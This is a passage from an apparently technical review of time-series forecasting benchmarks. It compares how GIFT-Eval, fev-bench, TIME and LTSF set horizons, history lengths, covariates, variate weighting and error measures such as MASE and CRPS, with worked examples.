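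| Frequency | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Hourly | 13 | 8 | 22 |
| Daily | 15 | 9 | 19 |
| Weekly | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Monthly | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Quarterly | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Yearly | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 55 | 50 | 96 |

About half of each suite is hourly or finer. Only GIFT-Eval includes intervals shorter than one minute, which fev-bench leaves out on the grounds that they are rarely used for forecasting. GIFT-Eval's two datasets sampled every ten seconds contain 22 series but make up six of its 97 tasks, because each dataset is tested at three horizons. The 22,974 yearly series from M4 make up one task.

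Shchur and colleagues checked whether this mix of frequencies determines fev-bench's ranking. They sorted the tasks into six frequency groups and gave each group equal total weight, which raises the influence of monthly, quarterly and yearly data. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and FlowState kept the first four places by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Toto dropped from fifth to sixth, behind TabPFN-TS, and Moirai-2.0 fell behind Chronos-Bolt.

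The change was larger among older methods. A combination of classical statistical models rose from 45.5% to 52.7%, while TFT, a deep learning model trained separately for each task, fell from 51.4% to 45.5%. So the choice of frequencies on fev-bench affects whether classical methods beat deep learning, but not which foundation model ranks first.

### Four ways to set the horizon

LTSF, the long-horizon suite from 2021, uses the same horizons for nearly every dataset, usually 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. These cover 1, 2, 3.5 and 7.5 days in the 15-minute electricity transformer data, but 4, 8, 14 and 30 days in the hourly data from the same transformers, because the readings are further apart.

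Aksu and colleagues set a short horizon for each frequency and multiply it by 10 and 15 to get the medium and long horizons. The short horizon is 48 steps for hourly data and for data at 5-, 10- and 15-minute intervals. The long horizon for the hourly transformer data is therefore 720 steps, or 30 days, the same as LTSF's. Ten-second data gets horizons of 60, 600 and 900 steps, or 10 minutes, 100 minutes and 2.5 hours. Daily and weekly data get only the short horizon, which is usually 30 days for daily data and eight weeks for weekly data. For M4, they keep the competition's own horizons.

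These horizon names don't correspond to fixed lengths of time. A "short" forecast in GIFT-Eval can cover ten minutes (IT monitoring) or six years (yearly M4 data). A "medium" forecast of five-minute data covers 40 hours, which is less than the 48 hours covered by a "short" forecast of hourly data.

In fev-bench, each dataset has one horizon per frequency. For transformer temperatures, the horizon is one day for 15-minute data, one week for hourly data, 28 days for daily data and 13 weeks for weekly data. Shchur and colleagues say their horizons reflect realistic forecasting needs. For competition data they use the competition's own horizon, such as 39 weeks for Walmart sales and 48 days for the Rossmann drugstores. Most other horizons come from a fixed table that assigns one to each frequency. The daily data for hospital admissions in Riyadh, traffic in Seattle and transformer temperatures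 therefore all have a 28-day horizon, although the people who use these forecasts plan for different periods.

Qiao and colleagues try to base each horizon in TIME on how the forecast would be used. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, each dataset's frequency and application and asked it to suggest short, medium and long horizons and explain its choices. They also drew on domain knowledge. Datasets with a low frequency or few observations got only one horizon.

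One of TIME's datasets records free spaces in 354 Singapore car parks every 15 minutes. Its horizons are 16, 96 and 672 steps (four hours, one day and one week). According to the prompt the team used, a few hours cover the time drivers need to reach a car park and queue, a day helps commuters plan for tomorrow, and a week is the shortest period that includes both weekdays and weekends. The test period is also one week, which gives 42 windows for the four-hour forecast, seven for the daily one and one for the weekly one. A public holiday in that week would therefore affect every weekly forecast.

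TIME keeps its horizons fixed in duration, whereas GIFT-Eval keeps them fixed in number of steps. TIME's short horizon for ocean currents is three hours whether the readings come every 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes, so it covers 36 steps with 5-minute readings but only 9 with 20-minute readings.

The table converts the four rules to real time for two common frequencies.

| Suite | 15-minute data | Hourly data |
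|---|---|---|
| LTSF | 1, 2, 3.5 and 7.5 days | 4, 8, 14 and 30 days |
| GIFT-Eval | 12 hours, 5 days and 7.5 days | 2, 20 and 30 days |
| fev-bench | 1 day | 1 day or 1 week |
| TIME | 3 to 6 hours, 1 day, and 3 days or 1 week | 1 day, 3 days or 1 week, and 1 or 2 weeks |

### Forecasts too far ahead

The rules differ most for hourly data, where the longest horizon is 30 days in LTSF and GIFT-Eval, two weeks in TIME and one week in fev-bench. Whether 30 days is too long depends on the data. Electricity demand follows people's routines, so a forecast for a Tuesday evening four weeks away can still be useful. Weather is harder to predict that far ahead. In their instructions for setting horizons, Qiao and colleagues limit hourly wind forecasts to seven days because accuracy beyond that "degrades to noise". GIFT-Eval's long task on data from the Jena weather station still requires hourly forecasts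 of temperature, pressure and other variables for the next 30 days.

Nobody can predict the weather at a particular hour a month ahead, so the best a model can do is forecast typical values for that hour and time of year. The task then measures how well models reproduce an average day, which is a legitimate skill but not what most people would expect a weather forecasting task to test. Qiao and colleagues also found that foundation models often forecast nearly flat lines for highly variable series, and that these forecasts can still score well.

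LTSF has drawn the most criticism for its choice of horizon, since it forecasts 720 steps ahead on most of its data. For its daily exchange rates, that is almost two years. Qiao and colleagues object that such fixed lengths ignore the application and the frequency. Shchur and colleagues cite earlier criticism that LTSF has unrealistic test conditions and over-represents similar datasets. Four of its nine datasets are versions of the electricity transformer data.

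Other researchers doubt the rankings themselves. Brigato and colleagues (2026) put their conclusion in the title of their paper, *There are no champions in supervised long-term time series forecasting*. Qiao and colleagues count it among the studies that found hard-to-forecast data and badly matched test procedures in common benchmarks. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) re-examine how researchers evaluate long-term forecasts in *Are we winning the wrong game?*

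### One horizon or several

Testing one dataset at several horizons shows how quickly a model's forecasts get worse as the horizon grows, which a benchmark with only short horizons would miss. Models can differ in this because of how they generate forecasts. The version of TimesFM in the original GIFT-Eval comparison produces 128 steps at a time, so a 48-step forecast needs one pass through the model and a 720-step forecast needs six. Each pass after the first uses the model's own earlier forecasts as input. Aksu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of TimesFM and Chronos at longer horizons to the errors that build up in this process.

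Shchur and colleagues accept that several horizons are useful for studying this sensitivity, but they avoid them in fev-bench because the resulting tasks are correlated and add little new information. In GIFT-Eval, for example, a year of hourly data has a test stretch of 876 hours, which fits one 480-hour window for the medium task or one 720-hour window for the long task. Wherever these windows lie, they share at least 324 hours, so the two tasks score forecasts of many of the same readings.

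Their own suite still includes some correlated tasks. It repeats some datasets at different frequencies, though not at different horizons. The four versions of the transformer data, for example, cover the same two transformers over the same two years.

Testing a dataset at several horizons also gives it more weight in the overall score. In GIFT-Eval, the 21 pairings with three horizons account for 63 of the 97 tasks. The electricity, solar and two transformer datasets have eight tasks each and together make up a third of the benchmark. The effect is larger in TIME, where all 16 nature datasets have three horizons and the 14 economic and financial datasets have one each. As a result, nature has 32% of the datasets but 49% of the tasks, while economics and finance have 28% of the datasets but 14% of the tasks.

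### How much history models receive

The time span of a history, like that of a horizon, depends on the sampling frequency as well as the number of steps. A history of 512 steps covers 17 months of daily data, three weeks of hourly data or 43 hours of five-minute data. Forty-three hours is too short to show a weekly pattern. One week of five-minute data takes 2,016 steps, just under the 2,048 that Chronos-Bolt and TiRex accept.

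The same model can receive different amounts of history on different benchmarks. Chronos-Bolt, Moirai-2.0 and Toto each keep the same maximum in the published set-ups for GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. TimesFM-2.5 receives up to 15,360 steps on GIFT-Eval and 16,000 on fev-bench, but Qiao and colleagues gave it at most 4,096 on TIME. About half of TIME's datasets have longer series, so the model's second place there might understate how well it can forecast.

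Classical statistical models get the least history. Both Aksu and colleagues and Shchur and colleagues cut it to 1,000 steps to limit computing time. In fev-bench, these models also can't use a seasonal period longer than 200 steps. A day of five-minute data has 288 steps, so they can't represent its daily cycle, which may explain part of the performance gap between them and the foundation models.

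### Cutting the history to 512 steps

Sikder and Pillutla tested how much history length matters by running four open models on GIFT-Eval twice. In one run, each model received the history length documented in its GIFT-Eval reference notebook. In the other, it received only the last 512 steps. They changed nothing else and did not train the models further.

They used the 70 tasks whose median series has at least 1,024 steps, since a series shorter than 512 steps would look the same to a model in both runs. These tasks come from 14 sources. Before running any model, they chose the calculation and the statistical tests, and used a fixed rule to set aside 12 tasks for exploration. They kept the other 58 to confirm the results.

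For each task, they divided the model's error with 512 steps by its error with the documented length. The overall effect is the geometric mean of these ratios, minus one:

effect = exp( (1/70) · Σ log( MASE at 512 steps / MASE at documented length ) ) − 1

MASE is the forecast error relative to that of a seasonal naive forecast. The test of whether an effect could be chance uses the total change within each of the 14 sources. If history length made no difference, each total would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore goes through all 16,384 combinations of signs and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed one.

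| Model | Documented maximum | Change in error, all 70 tasks | 95% interval | 58 confirmation tasks | 12 exploration tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 15,360 | +15.3% | +4.1 to +32.6% | +14.0% | +22.2% |
| Toto | 4,096 | +15.3% | +4.0 to +27.1% | +13.9% | +22.0% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4,000 | +6.2% | +1.6 to +10.4% | +6.1% | +6.8% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 2,048 | +2.7% | −0.9 to +6.2% | +3.7% | −2.0% |

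The effect is statistically significant for the first three models, even after a correction for testing four models. For TimesFM-2.5 and for Toto, the error rose on 64 of the 70 tasks and in 13 of the 14 sources. The effect is not established for Chronos-Bolt, because although its increase on the 58 confirmation tasks passed the test (p = 0.035), Sikder and Pillutla found that the test gives false positives too often for this model.

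On the same 70 tasks, the errors of the top ten leaderboard entries differ by 11.8% from best to worst. By the central estimates, shortening the history raised the errors of TimesFM-2.5 and Toto by more than this. But the intervals for both models begin near 4%, so the data does not establish that the effect is larger than 11.8%.

Much of the increase also comes from one source, the BizITObs monitoring data. Without it, the increase falls to 6.7% for TimesFM-2.5 and 9.3% for Toto. This source includes the ten-second data, in which 512 steps cover 85 minutes while the long task requires a forecast of two and a half hours, so a longer history can be expected to help there.

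Two newer models seem to depend on history even more. On the 12 exploration tasks, TimesFM-3's error rose by 31.8% and Timestral-209M's by 28.9%. With so few tasks the uncertainty is large, and the interval for TimesFM-3 runs from 5% to 69%.

The experiment shows what could happen if someone tested a competitor's model with a short history, or if two benchmarks ran the same model differently. It doesn't show that GIFT-Eval's current ranking is wrong, because the reference notebooks use the longer histories. When Datadog built BOOM, it found in preliminary experiments that models performed worse with 512 steps of history, so it chose 2,048.

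### Settings that leaderboards do not record

The documented length is only an upper limit, since a model can't receive more history than the series contains. Sikder and Pillutla calculated how much history the models received in the 48 exploration runs (four models on 12 tasks). At the median test window, the model received less than the documented length in 13 of the 48 runs. On the US births data, models with limits of 2,048, 4,000 and 15,360 steps all received 983. On daily M4 data, Toto received 79 steps in both runs, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of history length.

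The number of samples also affects the score. Toto forecasts by drawing random possible futures, which the evaluator has to turn into one point forecast. GIFT-Eval's reference notebook draws 256 samples and takes their median. If the user does not set the number of samples, Toto returns a single point forecast. Sikder and Pillutla compared both settings with the published leaderboard scores on the 12 exploration tasks.

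| Setting | Error relative to seasonal naive |
|---|---|
| Published leaderboard scores | 0.7699 |
| Median of 256 samples | 0.7698 |
| No sample count set | 0.8126 |

Leaving out the sample count raised the error by 5.5% overall and changed the result on single tasks by up to 28.6%. The overall increase is more than half the 9.3% spread among the top ten entries on these 12 tasks. The notebook's setting also switches on a cache and two numerical options, so the sample count is probably the main cause but not necessarily the only one. At 256 samples, three runs with different random seeds gave scores between 0.7692 and 0.7709, so chance in the sampling matters little.

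Benchmarks use different numbers of samples. Aksu and colleagues used 20 for Chronos in 2024, while Qiao and colleagues use 100 by default for models that forecast a full distribution.

Software versions can also change scores. Shchur and colleagues point out that an update to pandas, a widely used data library, may change which frequency the software detects in a dataset. This changes the seasonal period and therefore the scaled error, even if the forecast is identical. Their evaluation library saves the full task definition, including the horizon, test windows and error measure, with every result.

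Sikder and Pillutla propose that leaderboards publish five details for every entry:

- the history the model actually received, as a median and a minimum across test windows
- the number of samples and how the evaluator summarised them
- the number of test windows and the distance between them
- any scaling of the data before the model received it
- the rule that combines the task scores into the displayed number

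They argue that honest evaluations of the same model can differ in all five, and that nobody can recover these details from the files leaderboards publish today. The evaluation software sets three of them, so leaderboards could collect those automatically.

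## Counting variates and including covariates

After choosing the datasets and horizons, benchmark builders must decide what a model may use besides a variate's own history. On fev-bench, forecasting variates together lowers error by about 1%, while using covariates lowers it by 10% or more.

### Forecasting variates separately or together

A model that forecasts variates separately predicts a weather station's temperature from past temperature alone, and its pressure from past pressure alone. A model that forecasts them jointly uses all the histories at once, so a fall in pressure can change its temperature forecast. Most of the foundation models available in 2025 could only forecast variates separately. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) puts Chronos-Bolt, Moirai-2.0, Sundial, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex in this group.

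*TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs for joint forecasting. The original Moirai joins all variates into one long sequence and compares every part with every other part. Its memory use therefore grows with the square of the number of variates, which leaves less room for each variate's history. Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 instead alternate between layers that combine information across time within one variate and layers that combine information across variates at one point in time. Chronos-2's memory use grows only in proportion to the number of variates.

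Chronos-2 can process inputs separately or together without retraining. The user gives each input a group number, and the model shares information only between inputs with the same number.

| Use | Group numbers | Future values supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Three variates, separately | 1, 2, 3 | None |
| Three variates, jointly | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| One variate with one past-only and two known covariates | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Those of the two known covariates |

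A user can also give every series in a batch the same number, even if the series are univariate. Ansari and colleagues call this full cross learning and used it for their main benchmark results, and Shchur and colleagues enabled it for fev-bench. The series for GIFT-Eval's 370 electricity clients are formally univariate, but in this mode one client's history can influence another's forecast.

"Joint" refers to the information a model uses. fev-bench still scores each variate's forecast separately and averages the results, so a model gets no credit for predicting that two variates will peak in the same hour. That prediction would matter to a grid operator worried about two transformers overloading at once.

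### What flattening does to the comparison

GIFT-Eval's software flattens multivariate data for models that can't forecast jointly, splitting each series into its variates. The Jena weather record, for example, becomes 21 univariate series. A joint model can still use all 21 together, so the leaderboard compares forecasts of the same readings made from different amounts of information. If a joint model beats a univariate one, it may have used the other variates well, or it may be better at forecasting a single series.

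Developers also handle the choice differently. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) presents a model family that can use related variates, but the researchers forecast every GIFT-Eval variate on its own and treat the benchmark as a test of univariate accuracy. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) reports results for its model in both modes. In univariate mode, the model already matches or beats the other foundation models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, and its average rank improves further in multivariate mode. TIME has no covariates, so the improvement there must come from related series. Publishing both modes lets readers separate the two explanations, at least for that model.

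### From two variates to 100

Of the 144,246 series in GIFT-Eval, 140,711 have one variate and 3,522 have two. The two-variate series all come from monitoring computer systems. The other 13 series have 7 or 21 variates and are versions of four underlying records, which come from two electricity transformers, one set of IT monitoring data and the Jena weather station.

fev-bench covers a wider range, from 3 to 100 variates to be forecast.

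| Variates to forecast | Tasks | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | 15 | UK COVID-19 figures, macroeconomic indicators, air quality, transformers, IT monitoring |
| 21 to 54 | 15 | Ten Datadog tasks, three Jena weather tasks, two sets of US macroeconomic indicators |
| 67 to 100 | 5 | Datadog monitoring data |

Datadog supplies 15 of the 20 tasks with at least 21 variates, so a model's score on those tasks mostly reflects its performance on that company's data.

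Tasks called "multivariate" can pose very different forecasting problems. One has three UK COVID-19 series, and another has 100 measurements of running software. COVID-19 cases usually rise before hospital admissions and deaths, so each series could help predict the next. Among the 100 software measurements, some may be nearly identical and others unrelated.

The number of variates also depends on who builds the benchmark. Shchur and colleagues made two tasks from the same monthly database of the US economy. One is to forecast three indicators (employment, inflation and the federal funds rate), with four others supplied as past-only covariates. The other is to forecast 51 indicators at once. In TIME, Qiao and colleagues combined related variates into one multivariate series where they thought it appropriate and left the rest as separate univariate series. They made every variate a forecasting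 target.

### Why joint forecasting gains so little

Variates can be closely related without helping to predict each other. If two households turn on their air conditioning in the same hot hour, their electricity use is correlated, but one household's past use may add almost nothing to a forecast of the other's that already uses the other's own past. Another variate helps if it changes before the one being forecast, or if it provides a second measurement, with independent noise, of something that changes slowly.

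Shchur and colleagues tested the benefit by running the same models in both modes on fev-bench's 35 multivariate tasks. They also ran two models with and without covariates on the 42 tasks with dynamic covariates. Four more tasks have only static covariates, so 46 tasks have covariates in total. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of a model's errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so higher is better. The last column converts the change in skill score into a change in error.

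| Test | Model | Without | With | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint forecasting, 35 tasks | Chronos-2 | 54.4% | 55.0% | −1.3% |
| Joint forecasting, 35 tasks | Toto | 54.1% | 54.7% | −1.3% |
| Dynamic covariates, 42 tasks | Chronos-2 | 40.9% | 47.0% | −10.3% |
| Dynamic covariates, 42 tasks | TabPFN-TS | 34.1% | 42.5% | −12.7% |

The gain from joint forecasting is small, and the choice of tasks can matter as much. On all 35 tasks, Toto scores 54.7% when it forecasts variates jointly, slightly ahead of Chronos-2, which scores 54.4% when it forecasts them separately. Ansari and colleagues earlier compared the two on only the 26 multivariate tasks without covariates and found Chronos-2 ahead.

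They suggest an explanation based on Takens's embedding theorem, a result about dynamical systems. The theorem implies that one can often reconstruct the behaviour of a whole system from past values of a single variable. With a long enough history, a univariate model may therefore already have most of the information in the other variates.

Another possibility is that the other variates contain useful information and the models fail to use it. A benchmark score can't distinguish between these possibilities, so in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) built artificial series where they knew whether the other variates were useful. In one experiment, the target repeated a second variate exactly eight steps later and the models had to forecast the next eight steps, so the second variate's history contained all the values they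 had to forecast.

A simple linear regression fitted to that history had a mean absolute error of 0.001. TiRex-2's error was 0.801, compared with 0.804 when it was given only the target's own history. TimesFM-3, t0 and CITRAS-FM also gained almost nothing. Chronos-2 did much better. Even after Choi and colleagues added noise to the copy, using it reduced Chronos-2's error from 0.801 to 0.540, not far from the regression's 0.493.

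Extra variates can also increase a model's error. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues gave the models one informative variate and then added exact copies of it or unrelated series. Chronos-2's average error rose steadily with the number of copies. TiRex-2's error rose with just one unrelated series, while TimesFM-3's hardly changed in either case. The small average gain on fev-bench could therefore combine larger gains on some tasks with losses on others. The series in these experiments are artificial, either random noise or simple random processes, so the results show that models can miss useful information but not how often they do so on real data.

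### Which covariates help

Covariates also help a model from outside the group that built fev-bench. Meyer and colleagues tested t0-alpha, the smaller of their two models, on fev-bench with and without covariates. Covariates raised its skill score by 6.3 percentage points on the 30 tasks that have known covariates, such as planned promotions, and by 2.7 points on the tasks with only past covariates. Known covariates plausibly help more because they contain information about the period being forecast. Meyer and colleagues report that the gains are concentrated on tasks where the covariate plausibly drives the target.

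Some of these covariates are known in advance only in the benchmark. For example, in a task from a 2017 energy forecasting competition, fev-bench supplies the air temperature for the whole 168-hour horizon to help predict electricity demand. A grid operator would have only a weather forecast for that week. fev-bench's electricity price tasks are more realistic here because their covariates are day-ahead forecasts of demand and generation.

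Choi and colleagues examined the effect of treating an estimated covariate as known. They used three pairs from fev-bench: temperature and electricity demand, wind speed and wind power, and customer numbers and shop sales. Each of five models first forecast both variables jointly, then forecast the target again using its own median forecast of the covariate as if it were certain.

Probabilistic error rose in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, mainly because the models became overconfident. For Chronos-2 on shop sales, the share of true values that fell inside the 80% prediction interval dropped from 76.5% to 37.4%. When Choi and colleagues gave the model 100 possible paths for the covariate instead of one, that share recovered to 73.9%.

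A weather service's forecast adds information that a model's own covariate forecast doesn't. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much of fev-bench's 10% gain would remain with real weather forecasts, but the gain on weather-driven tasks is probably smaller in practice.

### Which models a suite without covariates favours

GIFT-Eval and TIME have no covariate tasks, which favours models that use only the target's history. TabPFN-TS shows this most clearly. In Ansari and colleagues' comparison, it ranks second to Chronos-2 on fev-bench's covariate tasks but eighth of nine foundation models on GIFT-Eval by probabilistic win rate.

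The two suites differ in other ways too, so a cleaner check is to remove the covariates from fev-bench itself. The published figures allow an estimate. Chronos-2's error relative to the seasonal naive forecast is 0.527 over all 100 tasks. On the 42 covariate tasks, it is 0.530 with covariates and 0.591 without. Its overall error without covariates would then be about

0.527 × (0.591 / 0.530)^0.42 = 0.552

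which corresponds to a skill score of 44.8%. The same calculation gives 38.1% for TabPFN-TS. The other foundation models ignored covariates in this comparison, so their scores stay the same.

| Model | Published skill score | Estimate without covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 44.8% |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| TabPFN-TS | 41.5% | 38.1% |
| Toto | 40.8% | 40.8% |
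| FlowState | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 38.9% | 38.9% |

Chronos-2 stays first, but its lead over TiRex shrinks from 4.7 points to 2.2, so including covariates accounts for about half of the original lead. TabPFN-TS drops from fourth place to eighth.

One objection to covariate tasks is that they favour models built for them, including Chronos-2 from fev-bench's own builders. A univariate model has to forecast shop sales without knowing about next week's promotion, so losing on such a task doesn't show that it forecasts worse from the same information. But a retailer knows its promotion plan, and a model that can't use the plan is a worse choice for that retailer. Researchers have also developed ways to add covariates to a univariate model after training, so its score without covariates may understate the accuracy a skilled user could get from it.

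The objection is somewhat weaker now than when fev-bench appeared, because TimesFM-3, TiRex-2 and t0 all accept covariates. Podest and colleagues report that Chronos-2 still has a higher skill score on fev-bench than TiRex-2. Meyer and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that univariate models such as TiRex still rank near the top. They suggest that accuracy on the target's own history may matter most, or that fev-bench may not isolate skill with covariates well enough. A benchmark can address both concerns by publishing each model's score with and without covariates.

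### How much each variate counts

Before ranking the models, the evaluator has to average errors within each task. In fev-bench, the formula is

task error = 1/(N · D) · Σ e(n, d), summed over all series n and variates d

where N is the number of series, D is the number of variates in each and e(n, d) is the scaled error on one variate. Every variate in a task therefore has the same weight. Treating the 370 electricity clients as one series with 370 variates would give the same average as treating them as 370 series. It would change the number of test windows, though, because fev-bench sets that by the number of series.

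Weights matter more when a collection mixes series that have many variates with series that have few. Suppose a collection contains one series with 100 variates and 99 series with one variate each. Model A has an error of 0.60 on every variate of the 100-variate series and 0.90 on each of the one-variate series. Model B has an error of 0.80 on every variate in the collection. The table uses plain averages.

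| What counts equally | Weight of the wide series | Weight of each single series | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variates | 50.3% | 0.5% | **0.75** | 0.80 |
| Series | 1% | 1% | 0.90 | **0.80** |
| Tasks, with all single series in one task | 50% | 0.5% | **0.75** | 0.80 |
| Tasks, with the single series in three tasks | 25% | 0.8% | 0.83 | **0.80** |

Model A wins if variates count equally, and Model B wins if series do. If tasks count equally, the winner depends on how the builder divides the single series into tasks, even though the forecasts are the same.

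fev-bench gives every task the same weight. The German electricity price is a single series with a task to itself, so it determines 1% of the overall score. One variate in a 100-variate Datadog task determines 0.01%, and one product in a task from the M5 retail competition, which has 30,490 series, determines 0.00003%. The task sizes published by Shchur and colleagues make it possible to calculate the weights under other rules.

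| What counts equally | 15 Datadog tasks | 3 M5 tasks | 5 electricity price tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Series | 0.01% | 72% | 0.004% |
| Variates | 0.6% | 71% | 0.004% |

If every series or every variate had the same weight, fev-bench would largely test forecasts of Walmart's product sales. Equal task weights prevent this, but a source's influence then depends more on whether the benchmark's builders split it into 15 tasks or three than on how much data it contains.

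## Measuring error on series of different scales

A forecast of national electricity demand might miss by 300 megawatts, and a forecast of hospital admissions by four patients. The average of the two errors, 152, has no unit and depends almost entirely on the electricity forecast. Stating demand in kilowatts would raise the electricity error to 300,000 without changing either forecast. Benchmarks therefore divide each error by a quantity in the same unit, and the choice of divisor affects which series count most.

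### Two measures for point forecasts

Suppose a small clinic counts its patients every quarter. A model receives the first two years and forecasts the third.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Year 2 | 24 | 32 | 44 | 32 |
| Year 3, actual | 28 | 36 | 50 | 34 |
| Year 3, forecast | 27 | 34 | 46 | 35 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The average error is two patients. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value:

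MAPE = (1/H) · Σ |y_t − ŷ_t| / |y_t|

where y_t is the actual value, ŷ_t the forecast and H the horizon. The clinic's MAPE is 5.0%.

MASE instead divides by the seasonal error, a, which is the average change from one season to the next in the history:

a = 1/(T − m) · Σ |y_t − y_{t−m}|, summed over t = m + 1 to T

MASE = (1/H) · Σ |y_t − ŷ_t| / a

T is the number of past observations and m is the seasonal period, which is four for quarterly data. The clinic's quarterly figures changed by 4, 2, 4 and 2 from the first year to the second, so a is 3 and the MASE is 2/3, or 0.67.

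Aksu and colleagues used MAPE in the original GIFT-Eval comparison. fev-bench and TIME use MASE.

### Measures for probabilistic forecasts

A probabilistic forecast consists of several quantiles, and the quantile loss scores one of them at a time. For quantile level q, it is

ρ_q(y, ŷ) = 2 · max{ q(y − ŷ), (1 − q)(ŷ − y) }

In the third quarter, the clinic had 50 patients. If the model's 0.9 quantile was 52, the loss is 2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. If it was 48, the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 2 = 3.6. Both forecasts miss by two patients, but the loss is nine times as large for the lower one because the actual value should exceed the 0.9 quantile only 10% of the time. At the 0.5 quantile, the loss is the absolute error.

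The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) averages this loss over all quantile levels:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ ρ_q(y, F⁻¹(q)) dq, from q = 0 to 1

where F⁻¹(q) is the forecast's quantile at level q. Benchmarks approximate the integral with nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, so a model's forecast for the most extreme 10% at either end doesn't affect its score. If all nine quantiles are equal, as they are for a model that returns only a point forecast, the average loss equals the absolute error.

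CRPS still has the unit of the data. GIFT-Eval and TIME remove it with the weighted quantile loss (WQL), which they report as CRPS:

WQL = average over the nine levels of [ Σ ρ_q(y_i, ŷ_i) / Σ |y_i| ]

where i runs over the values being scored. fev-bench uses the scaled quantile loss (SQL), which divides by the seasonal error, as MASE does:

SQL = (1/H) · Σ_t Σ_q ρ_q(y_t, ŷ_t) / a

This formula adds up the nine losses. Averaging them would make every score nine times smaller and leave all comparisons unchanged.

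To compute SQL and WQL for the clinic at only three quantile levels, suppose the 0.1 quantile is always six patients below the forecast in the table and the 0.9 quantile is always six above it. Over the four quarters, the losses total 6.0 at level 0.1, 8.0 at level 0.5 and 3.6 at level 0.9, an average of 1.47 per quarter and level. Dividing this average by the seasonal error of 3 gives an averaged SQL of 0.49. Dividing the same average by the mean of the actual values, 37, gives a WQL of 0.04.

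### Which measures let large series dominate

Suppose a dataset also contains a hospital 100 times the clinic's size, with 3,700 patients a quarter and a seasonal error of 300. Model A misses the clinic's figure by 2 patients and the hospital's by 330. Model B misses the clinic's by 5 and the hospital's by 300. The table assumes these numbers are the same in every quarter. It includes the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), which divides the total error by the total of the actual values and is the point-forecast counterpart of WQL.

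| Measure | Model A | Model B | Influence of each series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 166 | **152.5** | Larger series dominate |
| WAPE | 8.9% | **8.2%** | Larger series dominate |
| MAPE | **7.2%** | 10.8% | Size does not matter |
| MASE | **0.88** | 1.33 | Size does not matter |

SQL behaves like MASE. WQL behaves like WAPE if the software sums over the whole dataset before dividing, which Shchur and colleagues describe as the usual form. Qiao and colleagues average TIME's errors over windows, variates and series. If their software divides within each window first, large series don't dominate TIME's scores either.

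Both approaches can be right. A health authority that plans beds for a whole region cares about the total number of patients, so Model B suits it better. Someone choosing a model for an unknown new series has no reason to give large series more weight. Shchur and colleagues chose SQL partly because the M4 and M5 competitions used equivalent measures.

When MASE is averaged across series, a series' scale doesn't affect its weight, but its difficulty does. A series that is hard to forecast can have a MASE of 6 while an easy one has 0.6, so the hard one contributes ten times as much to the average.

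### Where the divisors fail

MAPE is unreliable when actual values are at or near zero. If the clinic had one patient and the model forecast three, the error for that quarter would be 200%, and with no patients the formula would divide by zero. In the original GIFT-Eval results for nature data, a classical method called Auto-Theta had 5.15 times the seasonal naive forecast's MAPE but only 1.03 times its CRPS. Near-zero temperatures or rainfall may explain the gap.

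MAPE and WQL also depend on where a scale's zero is. An error of one degree at 10 °C is 10%, but the same error in kelvin is 0.35%. On TIME's 15-minute coastal temperature and salinity data, TimesFM-2.5 has a CRPS of 0.004, which looks nearly perfect, but an unremarkable MASE of 0.88, likely because seawater temperature and salinity stay far from zero and change little. MASE and SQL avoid this problem because they divide by changes in the series rather than by its level.

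Scaled errors such as MASE are unreliable when the seasonal error they divide by is close to zero. For a spare part that almost never sells, the same weekday a week earlier usually also had no sales, so the seasonal error might be 0.02 units. A forecast that misses by one unit then has a MASE of 50. If the other 99 products in the dataset have a MASE of 0.80, this one raises the average to 1.29. Shchur and colleagues checked that fev-bench's tasks don't have this problem.

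Both measures also require the right seasonal period, which a software update can change. With a period of one instead of four, the clinic's seasonal error would become the average change between consecutive quarters, 9.7, and the same forecast would have a MASE of 0.21 instead of 0.67. MASE values from two papers on the same data are comparable only if they were calculated with the same period.

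The formula that Qiao and colleagues published for TIME computes the seasonal error as a sum over the forecast window instead of the history. A 16-step forecast of 15-minute data is shorter than the daily period of 96 steps, so the sum would have no terms. TIME's software presumably uses the history.

### Dividing by the baseline's error

Even after the first scaling, errors differ between tasks because some data is harder to forecast. GIFT-Eval and TIME therefore divide a second time:

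normalised error = model's error on the task / seasonal naive error on the task

fev-bench's skill score uses the same ratio. A value below 1 means that the model beat the baseline.

This second division uses the baseline's error over the test period, whereas the division inside MASE uses past changes in the series. For the clinic, the seasonal naive forecast repeats year 2 and misses by 4, 4, 6 and 2 patients, or 4 on average. Its MASE is 1.33, which is above 1 because the number of patients grew faster in year 3 than in year 2. Dividing the model's MASE of 0.67 by 1.33 gives a normalised error of 0.50.

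The table shows how the second division changes TimesFM-2.5's results on five of TIME's datasets. The baseline's MASE follows from the other two columns.

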